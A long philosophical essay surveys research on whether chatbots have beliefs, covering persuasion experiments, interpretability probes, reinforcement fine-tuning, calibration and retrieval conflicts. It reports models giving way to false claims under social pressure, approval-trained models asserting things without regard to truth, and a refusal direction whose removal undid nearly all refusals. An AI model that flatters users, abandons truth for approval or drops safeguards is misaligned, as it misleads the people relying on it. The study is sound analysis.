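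These results are less dramatic than they sound. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it asserted the falsehood or openly suspended judgement in at least one of five conversations. They don't report how often this happened, and they didn't try the same arguments on people. A philosophy student might leave a seminar on scepticism saying that she can't be certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and then count her change correctly at the bus stop. To find out whether a chatbot is like her, researchers would have to give it sums after it had given way. GPT-4o did build on its new claim, explaining that the horizon is a boundary and the sun circles overhead like a lamp, but a storyteller would do the same without believing it.

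Sokol and colleagues think that people protect certain core beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them, and that the models didn't protect these five claims in that way. This doesn't show that the models have no beliefs, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. But the result does count against the models on persistence, and also on revision, because a believer should change her mind for good evidence and not for the sake of a friendship.

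One reply to the objection from instability is that people are unstable too. Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that something has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and adults remember events that never happened, yet all of them have beliefs. So belief can survive some inconsistency, but there is a limit. Wilder says we can't really describe an agent as having beliefs if it is so disordered that knowing how it responds to one situation doesn't help you predict how it will respond to another.

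Another reply is that unstable answers may come from a stable belief, as in the example of the patient and the bet. Researchers can test this reply, and Smolin and Wilder's results support it for some of the weaker models. But it doesn't explain the flat Earth example. Caution about betting can explain why someone declines a good bet, but not why they assert what they denied ten minutes earlier. They may have changed their mind, or they may be humouring a persistent friend, and we can't tell which from the words alone.

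### Looking inside while the system decides

Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's internal representation of a claim changes at the moment the model gives way. Nobody in these studies did that, but in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B under milder pressure. In a typical prompt, they stated that, according to the Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, and then asked who manufactured it. The correct answer is Nissan. They kept only factual questions that the model answered correctly without such interference, and they let it reason before giving a final answer.

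To see which answer was stronger inside the model, they copied its internal activity at some point in the reasoning. They pasted this into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and read what the model wrote. If it wrote about Nissan, that point counted towards Nissan. They repeated this across many points and layers, worked out the share that produced each name, and subtracted the suggested answer's share from the original answer's. A positive result means that the original answer was stronger, and a negative one that the suggested answer was.

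| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Wrong answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Wrong answer from an unreliable source, such as an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source, such as an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

These are the median results for 300 factual questions. Mentioning the wrong answer had a small effect and asserting it had a much larger one, so the measure doesn't only reflect which words appear in the prompt. The reliable source also had a larger effect on both models than the unreliable one, as it should on anything that responds to evidence.

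The researchers then tested whether these states affect the choice. They strengthened the state for the answer that the model was not going to give, stopping just before the final answer. The balance between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they strengthened. Chance would give 50%. A shift counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same, so the model's answer may have changed less often than this.

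In another test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked the models to rate the strength of these states as low, medium or high after seeing 30 labelled examples. Llama was right about half the time on factual questions, compared with a third by chance, but barely beat chance on questions about what pronouns refer to. When the researchers inserted the state for the wrong answer into Gemma without changing the text of a factual question, the share of "high" ratings for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. A system's reports may therefore depend partly on what is happening inside it.

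It is less clear that the states are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs broadly, as representations of concepts that emerge in response to an input, but a strong representation of Fiat is not the same as a representation that Fiat made the car. When they told Gemma to treat the user's word as absolutely authoritative, the median fell to −0.49, lower than with a reliable source, even though an order to defer to the user is no evidence about who made the car. So the measure seems to track the answer the system is preparing to give, whether or not the system takes that answer to be true. Friedman and Duede's barrister, who argues for her client's innocence because her job requires it, might show the same pattern.

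### What the conversation loop gets credit for

An interpretationist now has good grounds for saying that a strong dialogue system believes, at least during one conversation, that a certain patient probably has kidney disease, because assuming this belief predicts the system's choices across different wordings, including some not used to fit the predictions. A representationalist has found states that push the system towards one answer, but still needs evidence that they mark the answer as true. Shanahan's objection still holds in a weaker form. A dialogue system can revise what it says in light of evidence, but all the new evidence has to come from the user, and a determined user can also change its answer without giving any evidence.

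None of this shows what the conversation loop contributes by itself, because developers had already fine-tuned the models in these studies. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions, Sokol and colleagues tested commercial chatbots, and Smolin and Wilder's strongest results come from finished products such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. To isolate the loop, researchers could give a base model Shanahan's hidden script about a clever and knowledgeable agent, ask it the same 16 questions about each patient, and compare its answers with those of its fine-tuned version.

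## Adding reinforcement fine-tuning

Of the five additions, only reinforcement fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It gives the finished system no new way to find anything out, so a fine-tuned chatbot still can't tell whether the pot across the room is full. If fine-tuning brings a system closer to having beliefs, it must do so by changing what the model's internal states are for or how the model uses them.

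### How a score changes the weights

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the usual procedure for training on human feedback. Developers collect prompts, including factual questions with only one true answer, and run the model several times on each. Workers rank the answers according to written norms, which typically include honesty as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any answer. In the standard version, it gives each answer a score $r$, and developers train it so that the probability that a worker prefers answer A to answer B is

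$$\Pr(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

The final stage changes the language model itself. A program samples a batch of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the average. It then adjusts the weights to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less so. Suppose the prompt is an arithmetic problem, and two of eight answers are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. In simple versions, the adjustment applies to every token of an answer, so if the working in a right answer contains a slip that didn't affect the result, training makes the slip more probable too.

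Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from the probabilities it started with. Without this penalty, the model can end up producing strange text that happens to score well.

### Approval and correctness

The ranking procedure rewards answers that raters approve of. Developers can also reward correct answers, usually by having a program compare the model's final answer with a known result or run the model's code against a set of tests. They do this mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

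Rewards for approval and rewards for correctness differ when an answer is convincing but false. Tidy code that returns the wrong total may please a rater, but it will fail a test that checks the total. The distinction doesn't depend on whether a person or a program gives the score. A reward model is a program that predicts approval, while a person who looks up Rwanda in an atlas before scoring an answer is checking correctness.

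Correctness checks also have gaps. A test may miss the case where the code fails, and two mistakes can cancel out to give the right number. A program also can't easily check whether advice to a grieving friend was good. Developers can combine the two kinds of reward, so a chatbot's manner may come from one and its arithmetic from the other.

### Boris Frump

Shanahan argues that fine-tuning makes little difference to what a language model really does. He imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and the other half hates. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", a base model might be equally likely to continue with a compliment or a crude insult. If raters favour neutral answers, the fine-tuned model might continue with "well-known politician". Shanahan thinks neither model is giving its opinion of Frump. Fine-tuning slightly skews the model's distribution over tokens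 towards words that users and raters would approve of, but we are still asking which words are likely to come next.

The mathematics fits this description well. If training finds the best trade-off between a high score and the penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities $P_0$, the new probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

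where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model gives 45% to praise, 45% to insults and 10% to a neutral phrase. If the neutral phrase scores 1, the others score 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25, training multiplies the neutral phrase's weight by about 55, and its share rises to 86%.

The formula is the same when the score measures correctness, so Shanahan's argument still holds as an account of the output. Some experiments also support it. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models trained on correctness with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that training had mostly made good answers easier to sample. Nvidia researchers reported the same year that longer training did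 produce solutions the base model hadn't reached, so the matter isn't settled.

But the argument is weaker for a model trained on correctness, because the question in Shanahan's paraphrase changes. If we give such a model the prompt "17 × 24 =", then by his reasoning we are asking which of the words that would pass the check are likely to come next. Only "408" would pass, and that depends on arithmetic rather than anyone's taste. If a model keeps giving the right result for long sums that nobody has written down before, its computation must depend in some way on the numbers. That doesn't show that the model knows the result, but we can no longer explain its success just by saying that it predicts what people write or like.

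Shanahan almost concedes this in the same paper. He imagines a system that makes guesses about an image, verifies them, perhaps by asking a human, and then fine-tunes its language model not to make statements that turn out to be false. He writes that talk of belief here "would perhaps be less problematic". Training on correctness works in a similar way, but in his example the system does the checking. With most chatbots, the developers do it before release, and the weights stay fixed while people use the product.

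### What a state is for

Shanahan also argues that the finished model matters more than how it was made. He thinks a fine-tuned model is equivalent to a base model trained on extra texts written by raters. Conversely, an astronomical number of raters working over geological time could turn a network that produces random tokens into a fluent one through feedback alone.

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander did much to develop, deny this. They hold that a state represents something partly because of its history. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later summary for the Brains blog, give two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information. For example, evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. If one fires when there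 is no edge, it misrepresents because it has failed to do what it was selected to do. A state can even be wrong most of the time. An animal that flees at every rustle is usually mistaken about predators, but the false alarms do it little harm, and fleeing when there is a predator saves its life.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to language models by distinguishing two functions. A model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and its success at this depends only on text. Feedback that rewards accuracy can add the function of producing true statements. Suppose a model is asked which country is south of Rwanda, an internal state leads it to answer "Burundi", and raters approve because the answer is true. If training keeps the state for that reason, the state has a function that depends on geography. A model that then answers "Tanzania" has made a mistake about Rwanda, not just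 chosen an unlikely word.

Probes couldn't show whether the bare model's states represent how things are or how people usually say they are. On a teleosemantic theory, the training history could help to decide which. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a fine-tuned model's states and outputs can be about the world, not that it knows or understands anything. The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), defends the same conclusion. They think that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough for states and outputs to be about the world, particularly in restricted domains such as board games, but they call this argument more tentative.

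When training rewards raters' approval, it is hard to say exactly what it selects, because raters reward what they take to be true. If most of them believed that Tanzania was south of Rwanda, training would favour that answer, and we might say that the state's function was to track the raters' opinions. The same problem arose in the frog example with flies and bees. When an answer key or a test sets the score, raters' misconceptions no longer affect it, although the key itself may contain mistakes. However, scoring a model's answers against an algebra key does not give a function to its state about Rwanda.

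A critic might object that the training history connects the model to the world only through the human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to such worries that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on other people, yet are still about uranium. Whether a state means something is a separate question from how it came to mean it. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, asked how a fine-tuned model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, since people also adjust the controller's internal states until it behaves successfully. Dennett's thermostat example suggests that a simple controller has too few states for them to be about anything in particular. But this answer depends on how rich the model's internal structure is, and much of that structure comes from training on text.

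Teleosemantic theories also have an odd consequence. Suppose two networks have the same weights, one because raters rewarded it for true answers and the other because it learned from more text. They will always behave identically, but a teleosemantic theory may imply that only the first represents Rwanda. An interpretationist will find this absurd. A teleosemanticist can reply that matching something isn't enough to represent it, since cracks in a rock that happen to match a coastline aren't a map of it.

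### From answers to aims

Patrick Butlin gives a different argument that reinforcement matters. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, he argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Such systems interact with their environment and learn to produce outputs that lead to reward. He thinks that those which also use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

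If he is right, reinforcement supplies something the bare model lacked. Stalnaker defines belief partly in terms of desire, so on his account a system with no aims can't have beliefs either. A bare model continues a liar's speech as readily as an encyclopedia entry. Beckmann and Butlin describe a growing view that later training shapes one character, the helpful assistant, whose behaviour the model then predicts by default. This gives an interpretationist a more consistent speaker to interpret.

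The argument is less convincing for a chatbot than for a program that learns to play a game. In a game, each move changes the position the program faces next, and a good move may not help until much later. When developers train a chatbot by scoring single replies, the environment is a prompt and the episode ends with the reply. The argument is stronger when they train a model on long tasks where it must deal with the consequences of its earlier outputs, as they do with agents that use tools.

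Training with a reward also doesn't mean that the finished model wants the reward. Someone who learned good table manners because her parents praised her may now have good manners without seeking praise. Similarly, a chatbot trained on approval might aim to please people, aim to answer accurately, or have no aim at all, and we can't tell which from the score alone. This matters for belief because the same answer can be evidence of different beliefs in systems with different aims.

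### Knowledge and truth before and after

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions that were trained further. It mainly uses two small models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

They first located the activity that matters when a model judges whether a simple statement is true. They recorded the model's activity on a true sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France", copied one piece of it into a run on a false sentence, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and measured how far this moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the relevant information sits. The maps for the Llama base model and its fully trained version were almost the same, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements.

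They also copied activity from one model into the other. This nearly always worked from the base model to the trained one, but often failed in the other direction. So further training kept the base model's ways of representing facts and added some new ones.

The direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changed either. Du and colleagues built a probe from the base model's activity on five sets of statements, then tested it on a sixth set in the trained model. It was 81% to 99% accurate, depending on the set, and never more than 2.3 percentage points worse than a probe built from the trained model itself. Pushing the trained model's activity along the base model's truth direction changed its answers about as effectively as pushing it along the trained model's own truth direction.

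By contrast, later training produced a largely new direction for refusal. The fully trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction linked to refusal in that model, it refused only 1%. When they instead removed the direction linked to refusal in the base model, the fully trained model still refused 95%.

This comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement, because further training also includes practice on example answers. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning gives a model its first states about which statements are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that the states already existed, since they claim only that further training preserves states that help to produce accurate answers. To support that claim, researchers would need to show that training kept the states because they helped, not that it just left them unchanged. They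 could fine-tune one copy of a model for accuracy and another for something unrelated, such as politeness, and see whether the truth direction survives better in the first.

### Confidence before and after

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are right, and likewise for other probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the base model was very well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between its probabilities and its success rate was 0.7 percentage points. After reinforcement fine-tuning, the gap was 7.4 points.

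Du and colleagues cite other studies that found later training tends to make models overconfident. They looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", units that can make a model more or less confident without changing which token is most likely, much as the temperature does. These units were largely the same before and after training, so something else must cause the overconfidence.

The reward itself provides part of one. Take a group of questions with two possible answers, and suppose the base model gives its favourite a probability of 80% and the favourite is right 80% of the time. If a program samples answers at those rates, it will be right with probability

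$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

If a model's favourite answer is right 80% of the time, the model earns the most reward for correct answers by always giving that answer. Training therefore pushes the probability of the favourite towards 100%, even though it is still wrong one time in five. The model then looks overconfident, although it may have as much information about which answer is right as it had before.

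Rewarding approval can also harm calibration if raters prefer answers that sound sure. But neither kind of reward has to do so. Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuned chatbots were often better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words or numbers than when researchers read it from token probabilities. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues had models state their confidence with each answer, and added a term to the correctness reward that works like the payment rule for honest probabilities. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

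The base model's good calibration is a problem for the view that fine-tuning creates belief. If a model has degrees of belief, and these are mostly reasonable, we would expect its probabilities to match how often it is right. GPT-4's probabilities did this better before fine-tuning than after, so a defender of the view would have to say that they did it better before the model had any beliefs.

There are two good replies. The first is that calibration doesn't prove belief. Training on text rewards a model for matching frequencies, and a table of past weather can be well calibrated about rain without believing anything. The second is that fine-tuning changes what the token probabilities measure. A doctor who treats every patient with an 80% chance of infection isn't necessarily certain that each one is infected. Similarly, a fine-tuned model's probability of saying "Burundi" may no longer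 measure how likely it takes that answer to be, only what it will choose to say. This second reply defends the claim that fine-tuning helps a system use its information in making choices, but not the claim that fine-tuning supplies the information.

### What the model represents and what it says

If the score depends on approval, a model's statements can change while its internal states stay much the same. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues studied this using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it.

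They measure this indifference by comparing two things across many cases: the probability $p$ that the model gives to a claim when asked about it separately, and whether it asserts the claim to a user ($y=1$) or denies it ($y=0$). Their index is

$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An index of 0 means that what the model asserts follows its probabilities perfectly, and 1 means that the two are unrelated. Since the formula ignores the sign of the correlation, a consistent liar would also score close to 0.

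Suppose a shopping assistant assigns a 90% probability to each of two tents being waterproof and 10% to each of two others (the figures are invented). If it tells customers that only the first two are waterproof, the index is 0. Now suppose training on approval leads it to call a third tent waterproof too, because customers like to hear it. If its probabilities stay the same, the index rises to about 0.42.

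Liang and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, including on a set of shopping conversations. They found that the models systematically became indifferent to truth when trained to satisfy the preferences people expressed. The models are small by current standards, and developers who reward accuracy as well as approval may get different results. But the study shows why a false statement from a fine-tuned chatbot is weak evidence of a false belief. The assistant may still represent the third tent as leaky, and a separate question or a probe might reveal this.

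It also shows that training for approval can weaken the connection between what a model represents and what it says, and the guidance check depends on that connection. A salesman who lies about the tent still has a belief about it, which we could discover by watching which tent he takes camping. A chatbot that only talks gives us fewer such opportunities, so if what it says stops depending on what it represents, the representation may have little left to guide.

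### Shallow dispositions

Raphaël Millière defends the view that feedback can tie a model's states to the world, but he is much more critical of the behaviour it produces. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), he argues that fine-tuning on human preferences reinforces shallow behavioural dispositions without giving a model the ability to reason about conflicting norms. For example, a user can disguise a harmful request so that being helpful seems to require answering it. People can often notice such a conflict and think it through, but Millière argues that language models lack a robust capacity to do so, even when they are trained to reason at length.

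His argument is about norms such as honesty and harmlessness, but it also matters for belief. If a chatbot tells the truth about Rwanda only because training made truthful-sounding answers more probable in ordinary conversations, it might say something else in an unusual one, as the chatbots did when Sokol and colleagues appealed to friendship. A dispositional theorist such as Schwitzgebel would then hesitate to say that the chatbot fully believes what it usually says.

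The refusal experiment supports Millière, since removing one direction from a model's activity undid nearly all its refusals. But Du and colleagues' other results limit his objection. The truth direction came mostly from training on text, so a model may have a shallow habit of saying what is true and, beneath it, a more stable state that marks statements as true. A user could break the habit without changing the state. Whether that state counts as a belief depends on what else it does for the system.

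### Which checks move

| Check | Reward for approval | Reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Content | On teleosemantic theories, helps where raters can recognise the truth | On the same theories, helps more, but only for subjects that developers can check |
| Guidance | Gives the system a steadier character, but can loosen the link between what it represents and what it says | Strengthens the link on tasks like those in training |
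| Revision | Helps if raters value good corrections, harms if they reward agreement | Helps if a model can raise its score by catching its own mistakes |
| Inquiry | No direct change | No direct change |
| Persistence | Makes behaviour steadier in ordinary conversations, less so under pressure | No clear evidence beyond the trained tasks |

How a model revises its answers shows most clearly why the kind of reward matters. Suppose a user wrongly insists that Tanzania is south of Rwanda. A model rewarded for user approval may learn to agree with her, and it will then look responsive to evidence when it is only being agreeable. Grading against an answer key would penalize the same concession. But if developers reward only correct final answers in conversations where nobody objects, the model gets no practice at telling a good objection from a bad one.

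## Adding retrieval

A plain dialogue system can get new evidence only from its user, so if the user contradicts its answer about Rwanda, it can't check another source. Adding retrieval gives the system a source of evidence besides the user.

### From question to passage to answer

In a common arrangement, developers cut a collection of documents into short passages, and a small network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda, the encoder does the same to her question. The search program then compares the question's list $q$ with each passage's list $d$ by computing

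$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{|q|\,|d|},$$

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. It copies the highest-scoring passages into the context, and the model produces its reply in the usual way.

The score measures whether a passage is on the right subject, not whether it is true. A page that wrongly puts Tanzania south of Rwanda may score about as well as an accurate one, because they differ by a single word. Unless the developers have checked the documents, the model has to sort accurate passages from inaccurate ones.

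Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. It adds passages to the input, so the model computes the probability of an answer given the question and the passages, rather than the question alone. If the program leaves the passages out next time, the probabilities return to what they were.

With web search, the system decides what to search for, which makes this a kind of tool use. It receives a list of results, each with a short extract called a snippet, and can either open some of the pages or answer from the snippets alone. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, measured how much search helps on facts that changed after a model's training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 24 of 103 open questions right. With search, it was right on 93.5% of the questions it answered.

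### Shanahan's Wikipedia case

Shanahan denied that his simple chatbot BOT had beliefs because it had no way to check its words against anything outside itself. In the same paper, he asks whether Wikipedia could provide that check. He imagines a system that regularly consults trustworthy websites and edits its own model to keep its predictions accurate. He concedes that the intentional stance "becomes more compelling" here, but only for the system as a whole. The model inside it still predicts sequences and has no more access to the world than before.

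This imagined system would edit the model, so its corrections would carry into later conversations. A retrieved passage affects only the conversation it appears in, so his concession applies less strongly to a chatbot that just looks things up.

Shanahan hesitates to attribute belief even to the more ambitious system. He says that when Alice checks Wikipedia and confirms that Burundi is south of Rwanda, more happens than an update to a model of word sequences in her head. She is a language-using animal who shares a world with other people. We know what to expect of someone who believes something because we share an evolutionary heritage with them, and we have no such basis for what we expect of a machine.

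Shanahan treats a machine's lack of an evolutionary heritage as a reason for caution about what we expect of it. If that heritage were a strict requirement for belief, consulting Wikipedia wouldn't matter, because no search program could supply it. We can test some of our expectations. For example, we expect people who look things up to be suspicious of an absurd page and to notice when a page is about the wrong country.

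### Changing a belief without changing the weights

Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, offers a stricter requirement than Shanahan's. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If someone believes something and has strong enough evidence against it, which nothing else undermines, she rationally ought to revise the belief.
2. She ought to revise it only if she can, given the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
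3. So if someone believes something and has such evidence against it, she is able to revise the belief.

In support of the second premise, Helton points out that someone who can't read Mandarin isn't irrational for keeping a belief that a Mandarin text in front of her refutes. She could take lessons, but what matters is what she can do now. Revising a belief means holding it less strongly, suspending it or giving it up. Revision can be involuntary, as falling asleep is, but it must be something the believer does. On Helton's view, a mental state that its owner can't revise isn't a belief, though it may be a supposition or a pretence. Stubborn people still have beliefs, because the view requires only that they be able to revise them, not that they tend to.

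This seems to be a problem for language models, whose weights normally stay fixed after release. Developers could retrain a model, but that is like the Mandarin lessons, because the model can't already do it.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn in context. A model often does better at giving Marie Curie's nationality, for instance, if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. They also distinguish dispositional beliefs, which people have even when they aren't thinking about them, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. In a language model, the weights would hold the dispositional states, and the activity produced by a prompt would contain the occurrent ones. This activity changes in response to evidence, so Helton's argument allows the model to have occurrent beliefs. Its stored states could still guide its reasoning without being beliefs. The model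 loses what it learned from a conversation when the conversation ends, but Goldstein and Levinstein note that people often forget things too.

The reply applies to only some of what we ordinarily call belief. Helton means her argument to cover dispositional states as well, so a model's stored answer about Rwanda would not be a belief, although the state it produces during a conversation might be. Alice, by contrast, believes the shop shuts at six even while she is asleep. The comparison with forgetting isn't quite right either, because a person who forgets a correction did change her stored belief for a while, whereas the correction never changes the model's weights.

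Helton requires believers to revise their own beliefs, so by that standard a document collection that only an editor can change does not hold the system's beliefs. If the editor replaces a faulty atlas page, every later conversation can use the new one, but the system has not made the change. A system that writes notes for itself would be a different case, because it could make such changes itself.

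### A false page about Rwanda

Before judging how well models revise, we need to know what good revision would look like. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gives Burundi a 99% probability and Tanzania 1%. The search program then supplies a page that puts Tanzania south of Rwanda. How far the system should move depends on how reliable such pages are. Say that a page of this kind would name Tanzania 90% of the time if Tanzania were the right answer, and 5% of the time if Burundi were. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of those two figures. The new odds on Burundi are

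$$\frac{0.99}{0.01}\times\frac{0.05}{0.90}=5.5,$$

or about 85%. The system should be less sure than before, but it should still answer "Burundi".

If the system had started only 60% sure of Burundi, the same page would lower that to about 8%, and the system should switch to Tanzania. So a system can adopt a false answer even when it reasons correctly.

A joke site that names countries at random should have no effect on the system, because it gives no evidence either way. A page that puts Norway south of Rwanda should barely affect it, because the prior odds against that claim are enormous. A page that correctly places Tanzania south of Uganda should make almost no difference, because it answers another question. If the system gets two independent and equally reliable pages, one naming Burundi and the other Tanzania, they should cancel out, whichever comes first.

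A system that merely defers to the page will always give the answer the page supports. When the page is good, such a system can't be told apart from one that weighs the evidence. Researchers therefore create knowledge conflicts, cases in which the supplied text contradicts what the model would say without it.

### From stubborn models to compliant ones

The first results suggested that models relied too heavily on their trained answers. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct names in passages with incorrect ones, and models still gave their trained answers about 47% of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Xie and colleagues attributed the earlier result to the crude substitutions. A passage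 with one name swapped may still contain details that fit the original name, which gives a careful reader a reason to distrust it.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested both kinds of mistake, rejecting a correct page and following a wrong one, with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. When GPT-4o's own answer was wrong and the page was right, it followed the page 90.3% of the time. When its own answer was right and the page was wrong, it still followed the page 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus followed the page about as often in the first case (90.1%) but much less often in the second (31.3%).

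Wu and colleagues also varied how far the false answers were from the truth. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a page and 30 mg, which is correct, when given an accurate page. It answered 45 mg when they changed the figure on the page to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when they changed it to 300 mg. In general, models followed a page less often the further its answer was from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their own answer. This roughly matches Bayes's rule, though GPT-4o still followed far too many false pages.

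More recent models also distinguish plausible claims from absurd ones. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found questions that a model answered consistently across different wordings, then gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that debris from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible alternative is that the planet's gravity made them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time with the agreeing passage, 71.8% with the absurd one and 33.7% with the plausible one.

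The absurd passages were therefore much easier to ignore. But GPT-5.2 was told to ignore every passage, and it still abandoned most of its answers when the passage was plausible. When Sun and colleagues instead told it to rely only on the passage, it did about 31 percentage points worse with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its answers. It couldn't fully separate the passage from what it had learned in training under either instruction.

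### True pages about the wrong thing

Real searches often return a page that is accurate but answers a slightly different question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared such pages with false ones. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the true but irrelevant passage might give the figure for 1 January 2016, while the false passage would give that figure for 2015. The study tested six open models of up to 32 billion weights and counted only questions each model could answer correctly on its own.

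| Passages supplied | Share of correct answers that changed to the wrong one |
|---|---|
| True passage about the wrong date, place or thing | 29.3% |
| False passage | 75.4% |
| Correct passage and true passage about the wrong thing | 0.9% |
| Correct passage first, then false passage | 3.9% |
| False passage first, then correct passage | 38.1% |

The gap between the last two rows is strong evidence against good revision. The false passage was about ten times as effective when it came first, even though both rows used the same evidence and nothing in the prompt suggested that the earlier passage was more reliable.

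A model misled by a true passage about the wrong thing may not have noticed the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether these passages applied to the question, the models recognised only 62.4% of the mismatches. But even when they recognised one, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when that passage was the only one they had. A person who says that a page is about 2016 and then uses it to answer a question about 2015 has failed to act on what she just said, so this is a problem for guidance as well as revision.

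Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to say that there wasn't enough information, roughly halved these errors, mainly because the models declined to answer far more often. It also made them less accurate even when the correct passage was present.

### Revision and compliance

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes compliance, in which the supplied text simply overrides the system's own answer, from resolution, in which the system detects that the two disagree and decides between them. The paper takes its vocabulary from the formal theory of belief revision but doesn't claim that the theory describes what happens inside a model.

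Recent commercial models look very compliant in the simplest test. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, in front of 450 questions. He also tried letting the model give its own answer first, in an earlier turn, before a user presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third version, covering 100 of the questions, he told the model that the document might contain errors and that it should use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

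| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence before the question | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| After the model had given its own answer | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% |

The high figures are less alarming because many of the questions were obscure. Without the sentence, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% correctly and the other two models did worse, so they often had good reason to accept a correction. A well-calibrated system would resist more when its own answer was right, and there was some sign of this when a model had already committed to an answer. In that case, Claude adopted the false answer for 95.3% of the least-known subjects but 71.7% of the best-known.

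In another version, however, Jeripity Venkata put a reminder of the model's earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence. GPT-5.5 then followed the sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right and 98.3% of those it had got wrong. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 56.6% of the questions it had got right and 83.0% of those it had got wrong. Because Llama followed the sentence less often when it had been right, by this measure it was revising its answers, while GPT-5.5 was only complying.

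GPT-5.5's compliance may reflect a reasonable reading of the request, since a user who places a sentence before a question often wants an answer based on it. The low figures in the table's last row fit this explanation, because they show that the models could still produce their own answers with the false sentence in the prompt. This suggests that they had accepted the sentence for the purposes of the task without believing it, as Friedman and Duede's barrister accepted her client's innocence. But the last row isn't decisive, because a warning that a document may contain errors would also make someone who sincerely believed it less sure.

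Evidence of belief would be stronger if a supplied claim affected answers to questions that weren't directly about it. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes a case in which fabricated evidence raised GPT-5's stated belief in misinformation and changed the advice it then gave. One case can't show how common this is, but it is the kind of evidence the guidance check requires.

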